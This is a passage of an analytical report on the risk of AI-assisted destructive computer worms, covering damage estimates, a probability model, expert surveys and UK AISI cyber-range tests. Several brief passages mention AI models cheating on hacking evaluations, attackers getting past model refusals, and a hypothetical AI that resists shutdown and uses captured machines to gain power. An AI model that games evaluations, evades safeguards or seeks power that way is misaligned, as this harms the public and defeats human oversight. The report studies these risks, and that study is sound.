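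However, the Toronto worm took a week to copy itself to about 20 machines, while the number of machines infected with WannaCry doubled about every 1.2 hours at first. A slower worm gives owners more time to disconnect their machines. The GovAI figures are therefore a better guide to what a destructive worm could cost than to how likely an AI worm is.

### How hard is it to make an elite exploit?

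Analysts at the US National Security Agency reportedly spent almost a year making EternalBlue, the exploit that both WannaCry and NotPetya used. Halstead and Righetti estimate that an elite exploit costs $100,000 to $1 million to make. Brokers who supply governments pay $1–7 million for one, while a program that locks or wipes files sells for only about $1,000. If thousands of lone hackers could make elite exploits, the price would collapse, so the high prices suggest that they can't.

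The April 2017 leak was an accidental experiment, because it made the EternalBlue exploit free to everyone. WannaCry appeared within a month and NotPetya within three. No other data-destroying worm since 2009 has done damage on that scale, which suggests that the lack of such an exploit had been holding attackers back. Russia could probably have made its own, but may have preferred to save such exploits for spying.

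However, although anyone could download EternalBlue, only North Korea and Russia used it to do damage on this scale, and even North Korea's worm was full of mistakes. Lone hackers may not have been able to write the rest of a worm before most computer owners installed the patch. If AI could make exploits but not help write the rest of the worm, it would add less to the danger. Halstead and Righetti think an AI that could make exploits would probably help with the rest too, since that work is easier and both depend on skill at writing code.

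They also used Claude to search a list of 287 zero-days used in real attacks. The search found about one elite exploit a year from 2020 to 2024 and five in 2025, none of which came from an ordinary lone hacker. Nobody outside the project has checked this analysis, and a list of known attacks misses any exploit that is still secret.

### Who would launch a worm?

Individuals repeatedly released damaging worms between 1998 and 2005. The ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 reached about 50 million systems and corrupted people's documents, apparently because its author wanted to prove his skill. Email filters and regular updates later made such worms too difficult for most amateurs, but probably did little to change amateurs' motives. Survey respondents estimated that the world has about a million hobbyist hackers and between 10,000 and 100,000 professionals who work alone. Halstead and Righetti are nearly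 certain that, among so many people, at least one would release a destructive worm if they could.

Organised criminals have more to lose. The Conficker worm, created by a Ukrainian group, infected about 10 million machines from 2008, but the group never used it for a major attack because the worm had attracted too much attention. States usually have better options than a worm. WannaCry's payment addresses received only about $250,000, whereas North Korea later stole up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange in a targeted attack. NotPetya also damaged companies in Russia, which may be one reason Russia has not released another worm like it.

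The evidence about criminals and states is weaker than the evidence about individuals, because it consists of a few cases and some guesses about motives. A government at war, or a terrorist group that doesn't fear arrest, might decide differently.

### What did WannaCry and NotPetya cost?

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both may be among the most expensive cyberattacks ever, but neither figure is precise.

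The NotPetya figure rests mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues. They found eight firms outside Ukraine that together reported losses of $1.8 billion, and estimated that those firms' customers lost another $7.3 billion. The total leaves out Ukraine, which had about three quarters of the infections, but includes lost sales that may have gone to competitors. A cruder estimate, based on the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the attack cost 0.5% of the country's GDP, is $2.6 billion worldwide. The head of Ukraine's cyber police described such figures as "rather arbitrary calculations".

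Halstead and Righetti estimated that WannaCry cost about $1 billion by scaling up an estimate of the damage to English hospitals. They got an upper limit of $4 billion by assuming that each infection cost as much as one by NotPetya, about $17,000. But published estimates of the cost to the health service range from £5.9 million to £92 million. Scaling those in proportion to the world economy gives $4.4 billion to $68 billion, so the true cost could be well above $1 billion.

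Damage estimates for older worms are even less reliable. At a 2003 congressional hearing, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

### How much worse could they have been?

Both worms did less damage than they could have. WannaCry contained the web address that let Marcus Hutchins slow it within hours, and NotPetya spread only inside networks it had already entered. Both came out after Microsoft had released a patch. Halstead and Righetti tried several ways of estimating what worse versions would have cost in 2017.

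| Assumption | Damage |
|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling for 6 more hours | $66 billion |
| WannaCry keeps doubling for 13 more hours | $3.9 trillion |
| The whole world loses the same share of GDP as Ukraine reportedly did | $408 billion |
| Owners replace 5% of the world's computers at $500 each | $50 billion |
| A worm spreads by email through 250,000 to 613,000 companies (three scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's) | $85–193 billion |

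Halstead and Righetti put the replacement cost at $25 billion, but their own inputs give $50 billion, because 5% of two billion computers is 100 million.

The trillion-dollar figure is not credible because a worm can't keep doubling once it has infected most of the machines it can reach, and owners would meanwhile be disconnecting theirs. Damage also doesn't grow in proportion to infections, since a company that has already shut down loses little more when the worm reaches its remaining computers. Halstead and Righetti put the worst case in 2017 at about $100 billion. For a major worm today they use a range of $10–150 billion, partly because security software has become better at detecting a machine that suddenly contacts thousands of others.

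### The arithmetic of the model

The model divides attackers into five classes by skill and money. For each class, Halstead and Righetti estimate the chance that an attacker could make an elite exploit within a year, the chance that the attacker could do the rest of the work, and the chance that at least one member of the class would be willing to release the worm. Multiplying these gives the yearly chance of an attack from that class. The table uses their own median values and assumes no further progress in AI.

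| Attacker | Estimated number | Can make the exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | About 1 million | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Professional working alone | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Team of 10, such as a criminal group | 100–1,000 | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| State with a team of 100, such as North Korea | 10–50 | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
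| State with a team of 1,000, such as China | About 5 | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

For a state like North Korea, for example, the calculation is 0.33 × 1.00 × 0.04 = 0.0132, or 1.3%.

The model multiplies the chances that each class does *not* attack and subtracts the result from one, which gives a 4.2% chance of at least one attack in a year. If an attack would cost $10 billion, the expected damage is 0.042 × $10 billion, or about $420 million a year. At $150 billion per attack, it is about $6.3 billion a year.

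The effect of AI depends greatly on whether it helps with the whole worm or only with the exploit. If AI raised the lone professional's chance of making the exploit from 0.1% to 25% and changed nothing else in the same table, the yearly chance of an attack would rise only from 4.2% to 5.8%, because most lone professionals would still fail at the rest of the work. If AI also raised their chance of doing that work from 8% to 80%, an invented figure, the yearly chance of an attack would rise to about 20%. At $10 billion per attack, going from 4.2% to 20% would add about $1.6 billion a year in expected damage.

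One weakness of the model is that it doesn't directly include the number of attackers. It treats everyone in a class as equally capable, so 25% means a one-in-four chance that the whole class can make the exploit. If instead a quarter of lone professionals could make it, that would be at least 2,500 people. If ten professionals were willing to attack, and each had a separate 2% chance of succeeding (25% × 8%), the chance that at least one would succeed is about 18%, not 2%. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better. Without one, the model may understate how much the danger grows when a skill spreads to many people.

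### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered the first wave in July and August 2025, and four experts and 13 superforecasters answered the second in December 2025 and January 2026. They had read a 16-page version of the research that left out the GovAI estimates.

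The survey asked respondents to imagine a particular amount of *uplift*, meaning how much more people can do with AI than without it. In this scenario, a study finds that an open-weight AI with no safeguards enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone and full time, to develop elite exploits within three months. The median respondents did not expect AI to reach this level until about 2030.

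They also estimated the danger directly, without going through the model's steps. The table gives their median answers for 2026. The two starting probabilities are approximate because they come from dividing the later ones by the reported increases.

| Estimate for 2026 | Group | Without uplift | With uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage | Experts | About 12% | 41% |
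| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage | Superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-destroying worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage from all data-destroying worms | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a very costly worm therefore roughly tripled in both groups. The added $1–10 billion a year comes from the step-by-step model instead. It covers only the first major attack, because that attack might lead to either copycats or better defences.

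Halstead and Righetti find respondents' estimate of total expected damage without uplift implausible because it is about ten times what the record since 2009 implies. A small chance of a very large loss may explain part of the gap. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected total, although no loss that large has ever happened.

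### How far can anyone trust these numbers?

The sample was small, and the experts were people whom Halstead and Righetti could easily reach, some of whom had already commented on drafts of the research. The experts' median willingness figures come from the second wave, so they reflect the views of four people. Nobody can later check who was right on most of the questions, because they were about an imagined situation.

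Each group's 90% range for expected damage is also wide, with the top between ten and a hundred times the bottom. Halstead and Righetti treat their results as a guide to the order of magnitude, and even that depends on judgments the groups sharply disagreed about.

The largest disagreements were about whether attackers would be willing to release such a worm. Halstead and Righetti gave a 4% chance that at least one team of ten experienced hackers would be willing to do so in a given year. The median expert gave 60%, and the median superforecaster gave 90%. For the most capable states, Halstead and Righetti gave 3%, the median expert 35% and the median superforecaster 5%.

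Putting each group's medians through the same arithmetic shows how much this matters. The yearly chance of an attack without further AI progress is 4.2% with the GovAI values, about 26% with the superforecasters' and about 38% with the experts'. (These are rough comparisons, because multiplying medians doesn't give the median of each person's own result.)

Past attacks give some help in choosing between these estimates. No major data-destroying worm appeared from 2018 to the end of 2025. If the chance of one had been 38% every year, the chance of a gap that long would have been only about 2%. It would have been about 9% at 26% a year, and about 71% at 4.2%. This is evidence against the experts' figures, unless attackers have recently become much more willing to release one. But there were two major attacks between 2009 and 2025, or about 13% a year, which is three times the GovAI figure.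 Both followed a single leak, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

The tripling is probably more reliable than the starting probabilities. Both groups estimated a similar multiple although their starting probabilities were far apart, and the result fits what happened when EternalBlue leaked. However, the estimate assumes the ability exists and doesn't measure how likely AI is to provide it.

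### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

The estimate of an added $1–10 billion assumes that AI gives defenders no extra help. This is unrealistic, because a model that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for a software company.

Security researchers often define the balance between attack and defence as the amount a defender spends compared with the least an attacker must spend to have a given chance of success. AI can shift this balance by helping attackers turn flaws into exploits and helping companies write patches. It has less effect on how quickly owners install the patches, since installing them may involve testing old equipment or shutting down a machine that people need.

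This delay is the main reason to expect more danger at first. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that half of users took about 100 days to install a patch. Halstead and Righetti think owners of widely used software now install 90% of patches within two weeks to three months. Attackers can work much faster. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model produced an exploit for a Windows flaw 31 minutes after the patch came out. Exploits this quick are most dangerous to owners who patch slowly.

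Defenders have a better chance over the longer term, because they can search software for flaws before they release it. Major operating systems get a new version about once a year, so Halstead and Righetti expect defenders to start benefiting 6–12 months after new AI tools appear. How much they benefit depends partly on whether both sides find the same flaws. If a program has ten serious flaws and its maker repairs nine, an attacker can still get in if their model finds the tenth, but gains nothing from finding the other nine.

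AI could make worms easier to make and still lead to fewer of them, if it mainly helped governments that had no wish to release one while companies used it to repair their products. The danger grows most when the new ability reaches people already willing to attack, so the way a company releases a model matters.

### Safeguards and early access

Halstead and Righetti asked respondents to compare two policies with releasing the powerful model's weights without safeguards. Under the first, the company keeps the weights private, trains the model to refuse requests for exploits and tries to stop users from bypassing the refusals. Under the second, the company gives an unrestricted version to vetted defenders, including Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Google, then publishes the weights four months later.

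The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would reduce the danger. But individual answers varied widely, and some respondents expected only a small effect.

They thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, since a capable group could get around a model's refusals or steal its weights. A group that stole a model could also sell exploits to people who couldn't make them. How serious this objection is depends on who is most likely to release a worm, because safeguards would do much less to stop a state than a lone hacker.

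Early access is meant to keep refusals from hindering defenders too, but several respondents doubted that four months would be enough to repair so many flaws. Some added that attackers would eventually get the unrestricted model. That objection is strong if much of the vulnerable software is still in use after four months, but weaker if defenders have repaired the worst flaws by then. Halstead and Righetti recommend neither policy because they consider the long-term balance between attack and defence too uncertain.

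### How far is this from extinction?

A worm that caused $10 billion in damage would count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53, which sets the threshold at $1 billion. But even $150 billion is about 0.2% of world economic output in 2017. A loss of several trillion dollars, which respondents considered possible but very unlikely, could cause a severe recession without threatening humanity's survival.

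The 2017 NotPetya attack on Ukraine is the nearest thing to a test of a worm on a whole country. According to a Ukrainian official, it wiped about 10% of the country's computers, and half of those were beyond repair. Banks, hospitals and the post office were hit, and some lost most of their machines, but the finance minister estimated the cost at half a percent of GDP. Recovery sometimes depended on luck. The shipping company Maersk could rebuild its network partly because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one server that held a vital backup.

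The dollar figures also leave out deaths and political effects. A patient who dies because a hospital can't open its records adds almost nothing to an estimate of lost business. In Scientific American, the Toronto researchers called the risk "enormous" because water, food, energy and health care all depend on networked computers. A worm that interrupted several of these at once could kill many people even if most companies recovered within weeks.

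To threaten civilisation, a worm would have to stop power, water and food supplies in many countries for longer than people could cope using stockpiles, manual controls and repairs. Causing physical damage is much harder than destroying data. The Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost $1–2 billion, including spying and tests on copies of the equipment, and may have delayed the programme by only several months. Even a long collapse of essential services would not necessarily kill everyone.

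A worm could also contribute to a larger disaster indirectly. A government might blame the wrong country for an attack and respond with nuclear weapons, or an AI system pursuing its own aims might use captured machines to gain power over people. The second scenario would require an AI system that has such aims, survives people's attempts to shut it down, and finds a way to turn control of computers into lasting control of the physical world. The GovAI model doesn't estimate the probability of any step in either scenario, so its estimate of billions of dollars in damage can't be converted into a probability of extinction.

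## How far can recent progress be projected forward?

People who cite the intelligent computer virus argue that a few years of fast progress turned one science-fiction danger into a laboratory experiment, so a few more years could do the same for others. AI has improved at hacking even faster than the people measuring it expected. Whether that makes some other danger more likely depends on what obstacles remain between the new ability and the harm.

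### Three practice networks

UK AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. An attack on one range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. A newer version of the model then completed a second range, Cooling Tower, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

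Both networks were small and had no defenders. UK AISI spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted way in. In December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the network in every run they completed.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
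| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The models also formed and tested theories about the network and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen on its ranges before. UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

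The test was still easier than a real attack. UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a user of the public versions could do. No security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists among the reasons for caution. Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that a model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of the same result.

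The jump from no successes to nothing but successes may also exaggerate how suddenly the models improved. An attack on a network is a chain of steps, and failing a single step can end it. A model that gets one try at each of 32 steps, with a 90% chance of completing each, would complete the whole chain about 3% of the time. With a 98% chance at each step, it would do so about 52% of the time. Real models can retry, so these numbers are only an illustration, but a modest improvement at each step can greatly increase how often the whole attack succeeds.

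### How fast is the trend?

To compare many models over time, UK AISI estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months.

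Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, applied a similar method to hacking with help from ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The table compares Lyptus's estimates with those of UK AISI, which also calculated a doubling time from METR's results on software tasks.

| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
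|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | Hacking | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | Hacking | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| UK AISI, made in November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| UK AISI, made in February 2026 | Hacking | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's data, since late 2024 | Software | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

All five estimates show fast growth, but small differences between them become large when projected forward. Over three years, a doubling time of 8 months multiplies the horizon by about 23, while one of 4.7 months multiplies it by about 200.

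Progress soon outpaced both of UK AISI's estimates. Going from the 16 minutes of Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to an eight-hour working day takes about five doublings, which would have lasted until late 2028 at the slower rate and until August 2027 at the faster one. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing every task in the collection that takes an expert eight hours or more. This comparison is rough, because there were only six such tasks and one model may lie above or below the fitted curve. UK AISI doesn't know whether the newest models belong to a faster trend or are a one-off jump, and it warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

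The measured speed of progress also depends on how the tests are set up. UK AISI limits how much computation a model can use on each task, which keeps results comparable but makes the newest models look weaker than they are. Cheating, which UK AISI found in all of its hacking evaluations, could make models look stronger than they are. These problems don't explain away the growth, but they do mean that projected dates aren't reliable to within a few months.

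### How much warning do open-weight models give?

An AI worm that runs an open-weight model can be no better than the best open-weight model available. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated on 16 October 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different methods, so the later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

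This gap is roughly how much warning defenders get after a closed model first beats a hard network. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports UK AISI's concern that a smaller gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

The usable warning is shorter than the six-to-seven-month gap. Outside testers were already assessing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the gap, counted from then, ends in March or April 2027. But UK AISI didn't publish the Zero Energy result until 1 December, and a hospital that first learned of the danger that day had perhaps four months left. That may be enough time to divide up a network, but it is far too short to replace old equipment.

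The gap might also change. UK AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in closed ones. If those jumps came from something other developers can't easily copy, defenders will have longer to prepare. If an attacker steals access to a closed model, as several criminals have done, defenders may have no warning.

Attackers can have a working exploit for a flaw before users can install the repair. Firefox's developers sometimes publish a repair in the browser's code before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, could turn such repairs into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Even a user who installs every update on the day it arrives would have been exposed. These exploits require the victim to click once, so they fall short of the elite exploits that a conventional worm needs.

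### Forecasts that were too slow

In their survey, Halstead and Righetti asked experts and superforecasters when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to make elite exploits. The median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster said 2029. In the survey's first wave, the medians were 2032 and 2030.

Halstead and Righetti now say that both dates look conservative. At the time of the survey, models were good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 exploited a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, and only in a test environment without some of the browser's normal protections. Given the same flaws, Claude Mythos produced working exploits 181 times. Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as good as Mythos, with no safeguards, would already meet the condition in their question.

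The dates may still be right. Mythos's most impressive known exploit took complete control of a machine over the network without the user doing anything, but it worked only on FreeBSD, an operating system that few servers run. Halstead and Righetti know of no exploit that takes control in this way and reaches more than 10 million machines. Experts with large computing budgets obtained these results, whereas the survey question was about hackers of moderate skill.

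### Dangers that missed their dates

People have also predicted AI dangers for dates that have passed. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist within three to eight years, and that its powers would be "incalculable" soon afterwards. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him. In November 2014, Elon Musk wrote in a comment on the website Edge that there was a risk of "something seriously dangerous" from AI within five years, or "10 years at most". By the end of 2024, criminals had used AI to commit fraud and make deepfakes, but AI had caused no disaster on the scale that Musk seemed to mean.

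A forecast by Dario Amodei is harder to judge because it was about what AI would make possible, not whether attacks would happen. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that, within two to three years, AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. No such attack is publicly known to have happened in those three years, but by 2025 several developers could no longer rule out that their models would help a novice attempt one.

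AI has learned to find serious software flaws sooner than Carlini expected, but the harm has come more slowly. In March 2025 he set aside, as an extreme case, a model that could both find unknown flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system) and discover a fast way to break a common kind of encryption. He wrote that such a model could obviously cause "mass havoc". Only about a year later, Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system. By November, according to Martin, the Linux kernel's developers had repaired more than a thousand flaws in a single month. The first of Carlini's two conditions was therefore met quickly, but the main visible result so far has been an enormous number of repairs.

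Examples like these can't show how forecasters err on average, because anyone can pick a few misses in either direction. But in these examples, the forecasts that predicted change too late were mostly about narrow, testable skills, while those that predicted it too early were about large events in the world. Fears about GPT-2 also belong in the second group.

The periods covered by some official warnings haven't ended yet. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said that AI would transform hacking within months, not years. Software makers were soon issuing patches at record rates, but three months later there was no comparable rise in attacks, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did not describe a marked rise in attacks until late November.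 The NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain that AI's abilities arrive sooner than their effects because people need time to absorb a new technology. They expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity and the internet. They call AI normal for this reason, and don't mean that its effects will be small.

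Public debate about AI often treats several stages of progress as one. Researchers invent a better method or model, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and eventually organisations change how they work to get the full benefit. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Factory owners, for example, gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers.

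On this view, a test score describes only the first stage. A model that passes a law exam can't necessarily do a lawyer's job, and even if it could, firms would have to trust it, regulators would have to allow it, and somebody would have to answer for its mistakes. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Models became very good at reading some scans, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists.

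Narayanan and Kapoor also think an AI system's power depends on what people let it control, so people have many chances to limit that power as they adopt it. They would put most defences against misuse outside the model. A model that writes a convincing email doesn't have the information to distinguish a marketer from a criminal, but the recipient's email filter can check for other signs of fraud. They point out that earlier automated tools for finding software flaws ended up helping defenders.

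### What must a worm's author wait for?

This is a strong argument against predicting mass unemployment or machine rule directly from test scores. It applies less to a worm, because many of the slow steps involve getting other people's agreement, and a worm spreads without it.

A worm's author has to wait until an open-weight model can break into varied machines, or until they can get reliable access to a closed model that can. Someone must also do work comparable to building a product, such as writing the kind of supporting software the Toronto worm relied on. But one competent team has to do this only once, and others could then copy the code.

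After that, most of the delays end, because victims don't have to buy the worm, trust it or learn to use it, and no regulator has to approve it. It doesn't need to be reliable either. The Toronto worm spread despite failing more often than not, whereas a hospital could never use a medical system with that record.

The limited number of reachable machines that can run a good enough model could still slow the worm's author down. So could habit, since criminals who already profit from directing AI agents may not bother with a worm. The delay between the Five Eyes warning and the rise in attacks might reflect such habits, or it might just mean that criminals couldn't get the best models, because Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations.

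Defenders, meanwhile, have to go through nearly all the slow steps. A hospital that wants AI to repair its network has to find the money, check that a repair won't stop a scanner from working, and decide who is responsible if it does. Martin reported that Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon quoted the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that problems of attack are technical and problems of defence are political.

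So slow adoption, which protects people from many of AI's possible effects, leaves them more exposed to this one. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that software makers adopt tools much faster than hospitals do and can repair a product for everyone at once. The record number of patches in 2026 supports that reply, but patches don't fix default passwords or protect machines whose owners never install them. The last part of their argument does apply to the worm, because backups and manual controls can limit the harm even after it breaks in.

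### Where models still fail

The models that beat Zero Energy still have clear weaknesses, some of them in hacking. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Like its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved none of the challenges in the top category, which Irregular calls elite. (That is Irregular's own label, with no connection to elite exploits.)

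These results show fast progress as well as weakness, since GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% of the challenges in each of the three lower categories. GPT-6 Astra also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so difficulty for people is an imperfect guide to difficulty for AI.

Models look weaker when the work has no clear test of success. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand against that standard. On research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

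This result and the Zero Energy result can both be right. An agent trying to take over a machine gets immediate feedback on whether it has succeeded, and can try something else if it hasn't. A researcher gets no such signal when a report misses the point. Epoch AI's test is therefore a good reason to doubt that skill at hacking will bring equal skill at everything else. It is much less reassuring about a worm, because a worm's task is mostly a series of attempts that either work or don't.

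### Plans for a named ability

The trend in hacking is strong enough to base plans on, but only plans about hacking. Models have just taken over a well-secured network that nobody was defending, so it's reasonable to prepare for a model that can take over a network with defenders. UK AISI's ranges and the worm experiments both lacked active defences, but AISI said in May that it would add them to its ranges.

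The official response to Zero Energy followed this pattern of testing for an ability and then preparing for it. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, the NCSC told all organisations that progress in AI had changed the risks they face. Constantin reports that the agency wanted them to reassess their resilience immediately, advice they could accept without believing in superintelligence.

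The same trend is little evidence for a danger if nobody has specified which abilities it would require. Hacking scores don't measure whether an AI system would pursue aims of its own, or whether mines and power plants could run without people. Someone who fears extinction may be right, but needs separate evidence on these points. If progress in hacking were enough to make extinction likely, it would make almost any imagined disaster likely too.

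Even within hacking, a projection soon goes beyond what people can check. If the length of the tasks that models can do doubles every 4.7 months, they would go from doing a day's work to doing a year's work in about three years. But the longest task in UK AISI's collection takes an expert 12 hours, so nobody could confirm that with the present tests. The question that Halstead and Righetti put to forecasters is much easier to settle, because researchers could give moderately skilled hackers a model for three months, under strict security, and count how many of them produce an elite exploit.
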